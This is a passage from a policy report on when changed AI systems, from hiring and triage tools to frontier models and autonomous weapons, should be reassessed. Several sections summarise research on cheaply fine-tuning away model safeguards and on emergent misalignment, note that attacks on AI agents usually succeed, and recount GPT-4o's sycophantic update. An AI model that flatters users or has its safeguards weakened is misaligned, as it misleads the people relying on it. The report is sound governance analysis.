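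The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop, in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the right guardrails, but its inventory listed both the monitoring procedures and the independent review as incomplete.

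Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. (Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days.)

Other agencies reclassified their systems as not high-impact, which exempted the systems from the rules. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant isn't obviously a basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the agencies that would have had to follow the rules also decided whether the rules applied, which is the same conflict of interest a manufacturer has when it calls a change minor.

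Later audits give some reason to doubt the labels and the records. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general said it needed to classify such uses better. The same month, FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the IRS had inconsistently tracked how it evaluated data quality checks for high-impact models. The Government Accountability Office found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries include little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform.

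All of this evidence is about paperwork, so it doesn't show whether an agency's review has ever caught a model that was getting worse, which is the main reason to have reviews.

### How a monitoring signal becomes a trigger

A yearly review can leave a bad model in use for most of a year. Monitoring can catch the problem sooner, but it leads to a reassessment only if someone has decided in advance what to measure, what result counts as an alarm, how to handle outcomes that arrive late, and who must respond.

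A hospital can track the inputs to its triage model, such as patients' ages and the share of missing blood results, and its outputs, such as the share of patients marked for immediate treatment. Both are available the same day, but neither measures accuracy. The share marked for immediate treatment might double because the model is failing or because a bus crash has brought in many badly injured patients. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs and outputs stay the same, for instance if a new virus makes a mild fever more dangerous. To measure accuracy, the hospital has to find out which patients really needed immediate treatment.

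Suppose the model placed 97 of every 100 urgent patients in the top group when the outside body certified it, and the certificate requires 95. The hospital sees 300 urgent patients a month, and the alarm goes off if the model misses more than 15 (5%). If the model is still as good as it was, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If the true rate has fallen to 94%, the alarm has about a 70% chance of going off each month.

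A smaller hospital with 60 urgent patients a month would do much worse with the same 5% limit. It would have a false alarm about every ten months and catch the same decline in only about half of the months. It could pool its results with other hospitals, but only if they used the same version with similar patients.

Suppose doctors need 60 days to determine from later diagnoses which patients were urgent. If the model gets worse on 1 January, the hospital won't have complete results for January until about 1 April. By then the hospital will have seen 900 urgent patients, and the model will have missed about 54 of them instead of 27. For some conditions the wait is much longer, as it was for the lung disease that Fibresolve detects. A hospital can shorten the delay by having doctors judge a random sample of visits every week, though this takes up their time and they may judge wrongly.

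The same-day signals are therefore still useful as early warnings. A sudden jump in the top group is a good reason to have a second nurse check the queue that evening, but not to withdraw a certificate.

**The duty to act.** The Council on Criminal Justice calls for a full assessment whenever there is evidence that performance has declined. Because this rule sets no threshold, chance variation in the results could make the smaller hospital pay for a full assessment almost every year. Responding in steps would make more sense. For example, the hospital might have two days to check for a simple cause, such as a laboratory reporting in new units, and the company two weeks to retest the model on recent patients. If the decline is real, the accuracy claim in the assurance case is reopened, and the nurses go back to ordering the queue themselves until the claim is settled.

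Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. The company has a commercial reason to wait for another month of data, and the hospital's managers may have cut staff because they expected the model to keep working. Before the first alarm, the rule should specify who has this authority and the deadline for acting.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering harmful requests. NIST concluded that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails, and said the proof supports replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. It recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

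The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The proof starts with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. A policy forbids infinitely many of these prompts, because anybody can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text. A "checker", which stands for the guardrails, confirms a statement if it can verify a proof of it.

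The argument then considers this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

*Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.*

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could go through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then output that x. It would need a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is only about 10,020 bits long. If it finished, it would be a program shorter than n bits that outputs x, so the statement the checker confirmed would be false. A reliable checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

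The proof is weak support for claims about attacks on real systems. The checker can't prove how long a program has to be to produce a prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need to know this to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. The prompts in the argument are also ones the policy already blocks, and the search program must be able to list them. The conclusion that every set of guardrails has a hole can't be literally true, since a system that refused every prompt would be useless but impossible to trick. The claim needs a further condition that the proof lacks, such as requiring the system to still answer most legitimate questions.

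Real systems also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and in principle somebody could list every harmful one. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but his practical objection to such a list is better. He argues that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt within the limit.

NIST's advice is still good, because plenty of other evidence supports it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. But the theorem doesn't show how common successful attacks are, how often anyone should review a system, or how much an update helps. It also has nothing to do with drift. The triage model could lose accuracy because its patients have changed, even if nobody attacked it.

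Certifiers should therefore avoid claiming that a system resists all attacks. They can state which attacks it withstood and on what date, and set a date for testing it against newer ones. The updates that NIST recommends also change the system, so each one needs a regression test before it goes into use. For example, a new filter that blocks requests for poisons might also stop a nurse from asking about an overdose.

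## When the general-purpose model underneath changes

A certified tool can change because another company has changed a model it relies on. Many hiring, medical and office tools now send their hardest work to a separate supplier's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The supplier updates its model for millions of customers and may not know that a particular tool exists. One update can therefore take hundreds of certified systems outside their baselines on the same day, even though their developers changed nothing.

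Nannini and colleagues explain that when an AI agent is built on another company's model, EU law regulates the model and the system separately, and a different firm may be responsible for each. A model supplier can meet all its duties and still release a version that makes a hiring tool worse. Lee and colleagues point out that most certificates rely on the assumption that the owner can freeze the configuration assessors examined, and that such updates undermine this assumption.

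### One update, from the supplier to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a certified tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs. The tool sends each CV to a supplier's language model, along with a job profile and written instructions, and gets back a score from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 70 or more go on the shortlist. The supplier announces a new version of the model and says it will switch off the old one in 60 days.

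The vendor starts with the supplier's documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model suppliers must give firms that build on their models up-to-date information about the models' intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine suppliers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for breaking the rules. But the vendor couldn't learn from even complete documentation how the new version scores shop assistants.

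So the vendor runs both versions on the same 2,000 past applications. The old version shortlists 500 people and the new one shortlists 680, because it tends to give higher scores. The vendor raises the cut-off from 70 to 76, which brings the number back to 500, but 120 of them are different people. When managers compare the applicants who lost their places with those who replaced them, they find that the new version marks people down for gaps in their work history. The vendor rewrites the model's instructions to stop this and has to run the tests again, because the new wording could affect other applicants' scores.

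The vendor may need a new assessment under Article 3(23) unless it planned for the switch in the original one. If the tests take three weeks, the managers' review two and the new assessment eight, the whole process takes 91 days, but the old model is available for only 60. The vendor would then have to choose between suspending the tool and running a version that nobody has assessed. The maker of a medical tool might also have to wait for a regulator or a notified body.

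### Pinning a version, and what pinning leaves out

The vendor had 60 days only because it had pinned its model version. Suppliers usually offer dated versions, which are meant to stay the same, and a general name that always points to the latest version. A tool that uses the general name can change overnight. Anyone certifying a tool should insist on a dated version and record it in the baseline.

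Pinning only postpones the problem, because suppliers retire old versions. Anthropic's documentation has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires publicly released models. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its programming interface. Those periods are longer than the 30 days after release within which the Pentagon aims to adopt new models, but shorter than many certification procedures. People who use a chatbot directly may get no notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then brought it back for paying users after complaints.

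A pinned model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of job and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A supplier may also change the filters around a model without changing the version name.

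A vendor can check for changes the supplier hasn't announced by sending the model the same 200 applications every day and comparing the scores with those from the original assessment. It should first run each application several times to learn how much the scores vary by chance. This check is cheap, but it won't reveal a failure that affects one applicant in 10,000 or show what caused a change. The vendor also can't see whether its test CVs have ended up in the new model's training data.

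Vendors have more control if they use a model whose weights anyone can download. They can keep their own copy for as long as they like, so no supplier can retire it. But they have to run the model themselves and deal with its security faults, and they may fall behind competitors who use better models. For most vendors, a contract with the supplier is more realistic. It should give them more notice than their reassessment takes, and the right to go back to the old version if the new one fails.

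### Update opacity

Even a permitted change can mislead the people who rely on a system. Ferrario and Hatherley study "update opacity", Hatherley's earlier term for when expert users can't say why an updated model gives a different output for the same input. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and after an update that experience may no longer apply.

The main example is an imagined tool for stroke patients, which recommends treating a patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. New software on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves a little and stays within the limits of the original assessment. But the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer.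 Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update follows a recommendation to monitor a patient who needed a transfer, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the model stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

To avoid overwhelming users with notices, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold stricter than the one for reassessment. The provider records a set of measurements when the system goes into use, repeats them after each update, and calculates the distance between the two sets. If the distance exceeds the threshold, users get a warning, even though the system still complies. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences. With made-up figures for the stroke tool:

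| Measurement | At the start | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes correctly identified | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| False alarms | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Patients over 75 sent for transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The total is 0.10, which would trigger a warning if the threshold were 0.05. The doctor would see a short on-screen notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and an auditor would get the full record.

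The calculation works only if someone has measured the relevant behavior. Without the third row, the total would be 0.02 and no one would be notified of the update. The method also hasn't been tested on real users, who may learn to dismiss the notice as they do most others. But the basic idea is sound, and it applies equally to the vendor of the hiring tool, which uses the supplier's model and needs to know that the new version penalizes career gaps more heavily.

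### The EU's one-third rule

Customers sometimes modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Under EU law, a customer who does this may become the provider of a new model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

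Engineers estimate training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. Take a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 billion) × (15 trillion) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of the original training compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. A company that trains the model on another 6 trillion tokens becomes a provider and has to document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on 30 billion tokens of medical text uses 0.2% of the original compute, far below the threshold.

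If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The model in the example falls just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If it isn't classed as a model with systemic risk for some other reason, and its supplier keeps the compute secret, the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 90 times lower, and a customer that modifies the model could become a provider as a result.

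The rule doesn't apply to the original supplier. Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its supplier does to it after the first large training run, however much compute that takes. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing those risks throughout the model's life, including after updates. But a hiring vendor can't tell whether its test results still apply from the fact that the model counts as the same under the guidelines.

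### Cheap changes that alter behaviour

A small amount of training can change a model a great deal. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 2% to 89%. Fine-tuning on a common set of harmless instructions also raised the share, from about 6% to 32%, so a company could weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

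In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans. The original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect went away. The amount of training was about the same in both cases, so no compute threshold could have separated the harmful version from the harmless one.

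If those 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, training the model in the earlier calculation on them would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.00002% of the original compute. The Commission's threshold is about 1.7 million times what this training would use. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same kind of misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. They also produced it using only the mathematically simplest kind of update to a single layer.

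These results show that compute is a bad measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. That doesn't make the one-third rule a bad one, because the rule is meant to determine who must do a model provider's paperwork. The European Commission says it wants most firms to be able to adapt models without taking on those duties, and a threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on 6,000 examples would cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. A hiring vendor that fine-tunes a model still has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, however little compute it uses.

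The gap arises when a very capable model is put to a use that isn't high-risk. If someone cheaply strips the safeguards from such a model, no new provider has to assess the result. The original supplier has to account for this in its own assessment, before it lets customers fine-tune the model or download the weights.

### What triggers a new assessment of the most capable models

The first safety frameworks from AI companies relied heavily on compute and elapsed time to decide when to test models. They used "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities at every fourfold increase and every three months, and OpenAI promised in a draft framework to test at every doubling. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By compute alone, a model with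 five times the effective compute of its predecessor would have triggered testing twice under OpenAI's rule, once under Anthropic's and not at all under Google DeepMind's. These rules have since been replaced, mostly by ones that depend on what has changed about the model or its use.

| Framework | What triggers a new or updated assessment |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | A material change in capabilities, tools or use; a serious incident; otherwise usually every six months for a company's most capable models |
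| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model; yearly review of the company's safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's, after amendments that brought the two laws closer together |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | A risk report every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model |
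| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | A new frontier model; an unexpectedly large gain from a smaller update; a change in release conditions that makes the old reports inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | First release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. It comes closest to the logic of an assurance case. The company must update its report when it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. The Code also asks for lighter tests at points the company sets in advance, which can be defined by compute, time, stage of development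 or access to new tools.

California's trigger is weaker than it sounds because SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It instead requires large developers to publish their own test for whether a modification is substantial, and they apply it themselves. A modification that meets the test requires a published report, but not anyone's approval.

Compute still determines which models most of these rules cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from later fine-tuning, and the EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the threshold stays the same, it will cover more and more models that are far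 from the most capable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, both unusually detailed for an AI company.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that each change looked helpful by itself, but that together they had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their clicks will tend to agree more.

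The update passed most of its tests. It scored well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran its usual safety checks. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, even though the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against good scores and happy users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

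A company that had pinned an older dated version of GPT-4o would have kept the same model throughout, but one whose tool followed the latest ChatGPT version could have spent several days with a model that tended to agree with the user. That tool might have given a CV a higher score if a manager had written "I was impressed by this candidate" above it.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let some users opt in to an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It said it had learned that there is no such thing as a small launch. It kept at least some of these promises. When it released GPT-5 that August, it published sycophancy scores and reported that early measurements of real use showed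 sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, compared with the latest GPT-4o. These figures are OpenAI's own, but they show that it had started measuring sycophancy.

### Compute, capability or the calendar

The main types of trigger can be compared by asking which changes each would have caught, and when.

| Change | A third of the original compute | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Review every six months |
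|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o update | Almost certainly missed | Probably missed | Too late, since OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Missed | Probably missed, because the model's attitude changed more than its skills | Up to six months late |
| Letting a model use a new tool | Missed, because no training is needed | Caught, if the testers use the tool | Up to six months late |
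| A much larger training run | Caught before it starts | Caught once there is a model to test | Up to six months late |

Compute does badly on every row except the last, but unlike the others, it is roughly known before training begins, so a company can warn a regulator and prepare its tests in advance. It is also hard to dispute afterwards. High compute is therefore a good reason to start an assessment, though low compute is a very poor reason to skip one.

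Measured capability follows actual risk more closely, and the companies were right to move towards it. But companies tend to measure the risks they already fear. Tests for help with biological weapons would not have detected flattery, and a trigger worded as "meaningful new capabilities" lets the company decide what is meaningful. A capability trigger also depends on someone having run the tests, so it can't be used to decide whether to run them.

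Reassessing a model on a fixed schedule is worthwhile, even though a model doesn't become dangerous just because six months have passed. A schedule is useful for the same reasons as an expiry date on a certificate, and it gives people a set time to try new attacks on an old model.

Each release should therefore trigger a first check. Every new version, however small, should go through the same inexpensive tests of ability and behaviour, and a few experienced people should talk to it and have the power to block its release. A bad result, a new tool or a new group of users would then call for the full assessment. OpenAI came to a similar view in hindsight, and the cost is modest for a company that releases updates every few weeks.

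Hiring and medical vendors need their own version of this, because the frontier frameworks address catastrophic risks. Even if a supplier shows convincingly that its new model won't help anyone build a weapon, the model may still mark down every applicant who took two years off to look after a child.

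## Retesting and legal review of changed military systems

A hiring tool and a system that ranks bombing targets can run on the same general-purpose model, but the EU's AI Act covers only the first. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company builds them. The preamble explains that member states are responsible for national security, and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

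The exclusion depends on how people use the system, so a new use can end it. If an army lends its drone surveillance software to the police to look for suspects, the Act applies to the police use. While only the military uses the system, nobody has to determine whether a change is a substantial modification. Each country's defence ministry sets the rules on retesting, and the law of war governs legality.

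### Retesting under Directive 3000.09

The US has published some of the most detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is departmental policy rather than a law passed by Congress. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

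A new weapon goes through test and evaluation, in which testers measure its performance and judge whether it is fit for use. After the first full operational test, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use the department's best methods, with automated tools and simulation where feasible, and look for any new "operating states".

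Suppose a navy's uncrewed boat hunts enemy missile boats. It has four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning to base. If it loses radio contact while tracking a ship, it returns to base. An update lets it attack in that situation instead. This changes the list of permitted moves between states, which the directive calls the state transition matrix, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require a new operational test of the whole boat.

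This approach works well for conventional software, but retraining the network that recognises ships may leave the matrix unchanged. The boat still moves from searching to tracking when it detects a missile boat, but the network now uses different criteria to identify one. The general duty to retest still applies. But the directive doesn't define "critical safety features", so a programme office could test the abort command and the limits on where the boat may go, and pay little attention to whether the retrained network mistakes more fishing boats for targets.

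The previous version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was stricter about the method, requiring a regression test of the software after any change. The 2023 version dropped that term and gave the test director more discretion over what to repeat. However, it newly required the service that owns a weapon to monitor it and identify when changes in its design or operating environment call for more testing. An enemy's new decoy can therefore lead to a retest even if the weapon has not changed.

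The directive also requires the developer to show, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible in a war, where the enemy keeps adapting, but it means that the Pentagon approves these weapons partly because the approved versions can be replaced quickly.

### When senior officials must review a weapon again

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

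A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The 2023 directive lists five things that could differ:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which it is meant to operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures the enemy is expected to use

None of the civilian rules for aircraft, railways or medical devices has an equivalent of the last item. But the clause applies to "modified versions" of a weapon, so if the enemy starts disguising its missile boats as trawlers and the navy leaves its own boat unchanged, it's unclear whether the clause applies. The duty to monitor would still apply, but that leads to more testing and not necessarily to a decision by senior officials.

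As with railways and aircraft, the organisation that wants the change usually makes the first judgement. A working group can advise a service on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when asked.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. They include all semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. A weapon can lose its exemption if its use changes. For example, a commander would need specific approval before using a ship's automatic defence gun to attack people on shore, because the gun would no longer be defending the ship against objects.

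The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from such waivers, but the 2023 version omits that exclusion. This may make little practical difference, because another part of the directive requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies one of these weapons.

### The missing revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and to review it every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version's rules on changes to systems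 still seem to be in force. The Pentagon published both earlier versions, but it could have issued a revision privately.

NSPM-11 requires "rigorous" testing of AI systems, but the memorandum itself doesn't specify which changes should trigger a retest. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, including methods for maintaining high-security systems after they enter service. It allows these methods to be classified.

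A yearly review would update the directive, which is useful when the technology is changing this fast, but it would not require anyone to reassess a particular weapon. A missile approved in 2027 could go through five yearly reviews of the directive without being reassessed.

The revision also needs to account for a new organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one command, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command would have "service-like authorities", and part of its mission would be to build uncrewed systems rapidly. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to test changes, while the duties of ordinary combatant commands cover only how they use weapons.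 If the new command buys and modifies its own drones, the revision needs to add it to the organisations that must test changes.

Congress could also legislate. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can't rewrite or waive a statute by itself, as it can with a directive.

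### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers more than weapons. It applies to AI throughout the armed forces, including software that only advises people. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for its AI. The more serious a system's ethical risks, the more senior the person who must accept them, up to ministers. Teams must manage those risks throughout the system's life.

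The American directive is more specific about which changes need senior approval. It lists five, and an engineer can check an update against them. The British policy covers more systems and makes it easier to find the person responsible for each one. That matters after a change, because a list of triggers is of little use if nobody has the job of checking it. But a policy that relies on named officers depends on them hearing about each update and being willing to delay one.

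### Weapons review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. This weapons review is separate from testing whether the weapon works, since even a very accurate weapon can be illegal, for instance because it uses poison gas.

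More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The US and Iran have not ratified it, and Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined. But the US has had its own policy of reviewing weapons since 1974, and the 2023 directive explicitly includes modifications.

Each state reviews its own weapons. The treaty doesn't require states to publish the results, and no international body checks the reviews. Only a minority of member states are publicly known to have a regular review procedure.

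The treaty doesn't define a "new" weapon. A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the term to existing weapons whose function a state has altered, and to weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. Taken literally, this would cover almost every software patch, and no state has enough lawyers to review them all.

A more practical test is whether the change affects a fact the lawyers relied on. For an ordinary shell, those facts are mostly physical, such as the size of the blast, and a software update to the gun's maintenance log would not change them. For an autonomous weapon, the lawyers have to know how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which depends on the learned model. Retraining the model can therefore remove the basis for the legal conclusion, even if the weapon's warhead, targets and name stay the same.

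Suppose that in tests a navy's uncrewed boat mistook 2% of civilian boats for missile boats, and the lawyers accepted this for use in waters with little civilian traffic. The navy then retrains the network, which now finds 94% of missile boats instead of 88% but mistakes 5% of civilian boats for missile boats. The lawyers should review the system again, even though a commander might call this an improvement, because the error rate they relied on has more than doubled. If that rate had stayed at 2% for every common type of civilian boat, a short note recording that the earlier conclusion still held would probably be enough.

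Now suppose the navy leaves the software unchanged but moves the boat from a quiet northern sea to a busy gulf. In the northern sea, it met about 10 civilian boats a day and mistook 2% of them for targets, or roughly one every five days. In the gulf it meets 500 a day, so the same error rate produces 10 mistakes a day, and the risk to civilians is 50 times higher. The civilian boats there are probably also of different types, so the 2% figure may no longer be right.

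Lawyers normally judge a weapon by its expected use at the time of the review. If they expected the boat to be used only in the quiet sea, their conclusion doesn't cover the gulf. Other rules already require a commander to take precautions before each attack and to call it off if it would hit civilians, so some would argue that Article 36 isn't meant for this. But a commander can't take sensible precautions without knowing how the boat behaves in crowded water, and finding that out is a job for testers and reviewers.

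The table shows how the American and treaty rules would probably apply to changes in the boat or its use.

| Change | Retest under Directive 3000.09 | New senior review | New legal review under Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more images of the same ships | Yes | Only if the algorithm differs enough to fall outside the approval | If it changes facts the lawyers relied on |
| The same software in a busier sea | If monitoring shows a need | Probably, if the approval was limited to quiet waters, though the clause covers only modified versions | Probably, if the lawyers expected only quiet waters |
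| New software for attacking lorries on shore | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| The enemy disguises its boats as trawlers | If monitoring shows a need | Unclear | Unclear |

### Reviewing a weapon repeatedly, including in use

The US already reviews autonomous weapons twice, with a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. Some lawyers want to go further and repeat the review throughout the weapon's life. Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, is a prominent supporter of this approach. For the uncrewed boat, such an iterative review might work like this:

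1. At the design stage, lawyers and engineers agree on the boat's targets, the waters it may enter and the error rates that the law could tolerate there.
2. After testing, the lawyers compare the measured error rates with those limits and attach conditions to their approval, such as "no more than 50 civilian boats a day".
3. Before each deployment, planners check whether the new area meets the conditions.
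4. In use, analysts examine a sample of the boat's recordings to see whether it behaves as it did in the tests.
5. After each retraining or unexpected result, the lawyers decide which of their earlier conclusions they have to reopen.

The fourth step, assessment in deployment, needs a threshold agreed in advance, like the monthly alarm for the triage model. For example, if analysts check recordings of 300 civilian boats a month, the accepted error rate of 2% would mean about 6 mistakes, and the alarm might go off at 12.

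There are several good objections to assessing weapons in deployment, and the most serious is moral. A weapons review is supposed to happen before anyone uses the weapon, but some of the evidence from deployment comes from attacks on real people. Civilians near the target never agreed to take part and can't opt out. An army could also use the promise of later checks as an excuse to field a weapon that it hasn't finished testing.

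The evidence may also be poor. Doctors usually find out within a few months when a hospital's triage model makes a mistake, but when a boat sinks a ship at night in enemy waters, the proof may be on the seabed, and each side has reasons to dispute who was on board. Analysts who know that the boat fired may also assume it had good grounds. The sample is least reliable for the encounters that matter most, those in which the boat fired.

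A weapon whose makers retrain it every week would need 52 checks a year, and many states struggle to do a single review. Rejecting a weapon also becomes harder once it is in service, both for the same reasons that California's officials might hesitate to stop a popular robotaxi service and because the reviewers work for the government that is fighting the war.

The first objection strongly supports a demanding review before fielding, but it doesn't count against reassessing the boat afterwards. Without reassessment, the same civilians face the same risk and nobody learns from it. A reasonable compromise would be to forbid counting evidence expected from combat towards passing the first review. Later assessment could then narrow or withdraw an approval, but could not be used to excuse a missing test.

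### The November 2026 conference

A new treaty could have settled when states have to reassess an autonomous weapon, and the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the most likely place for one. Its members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to agree on treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the US and Russia.

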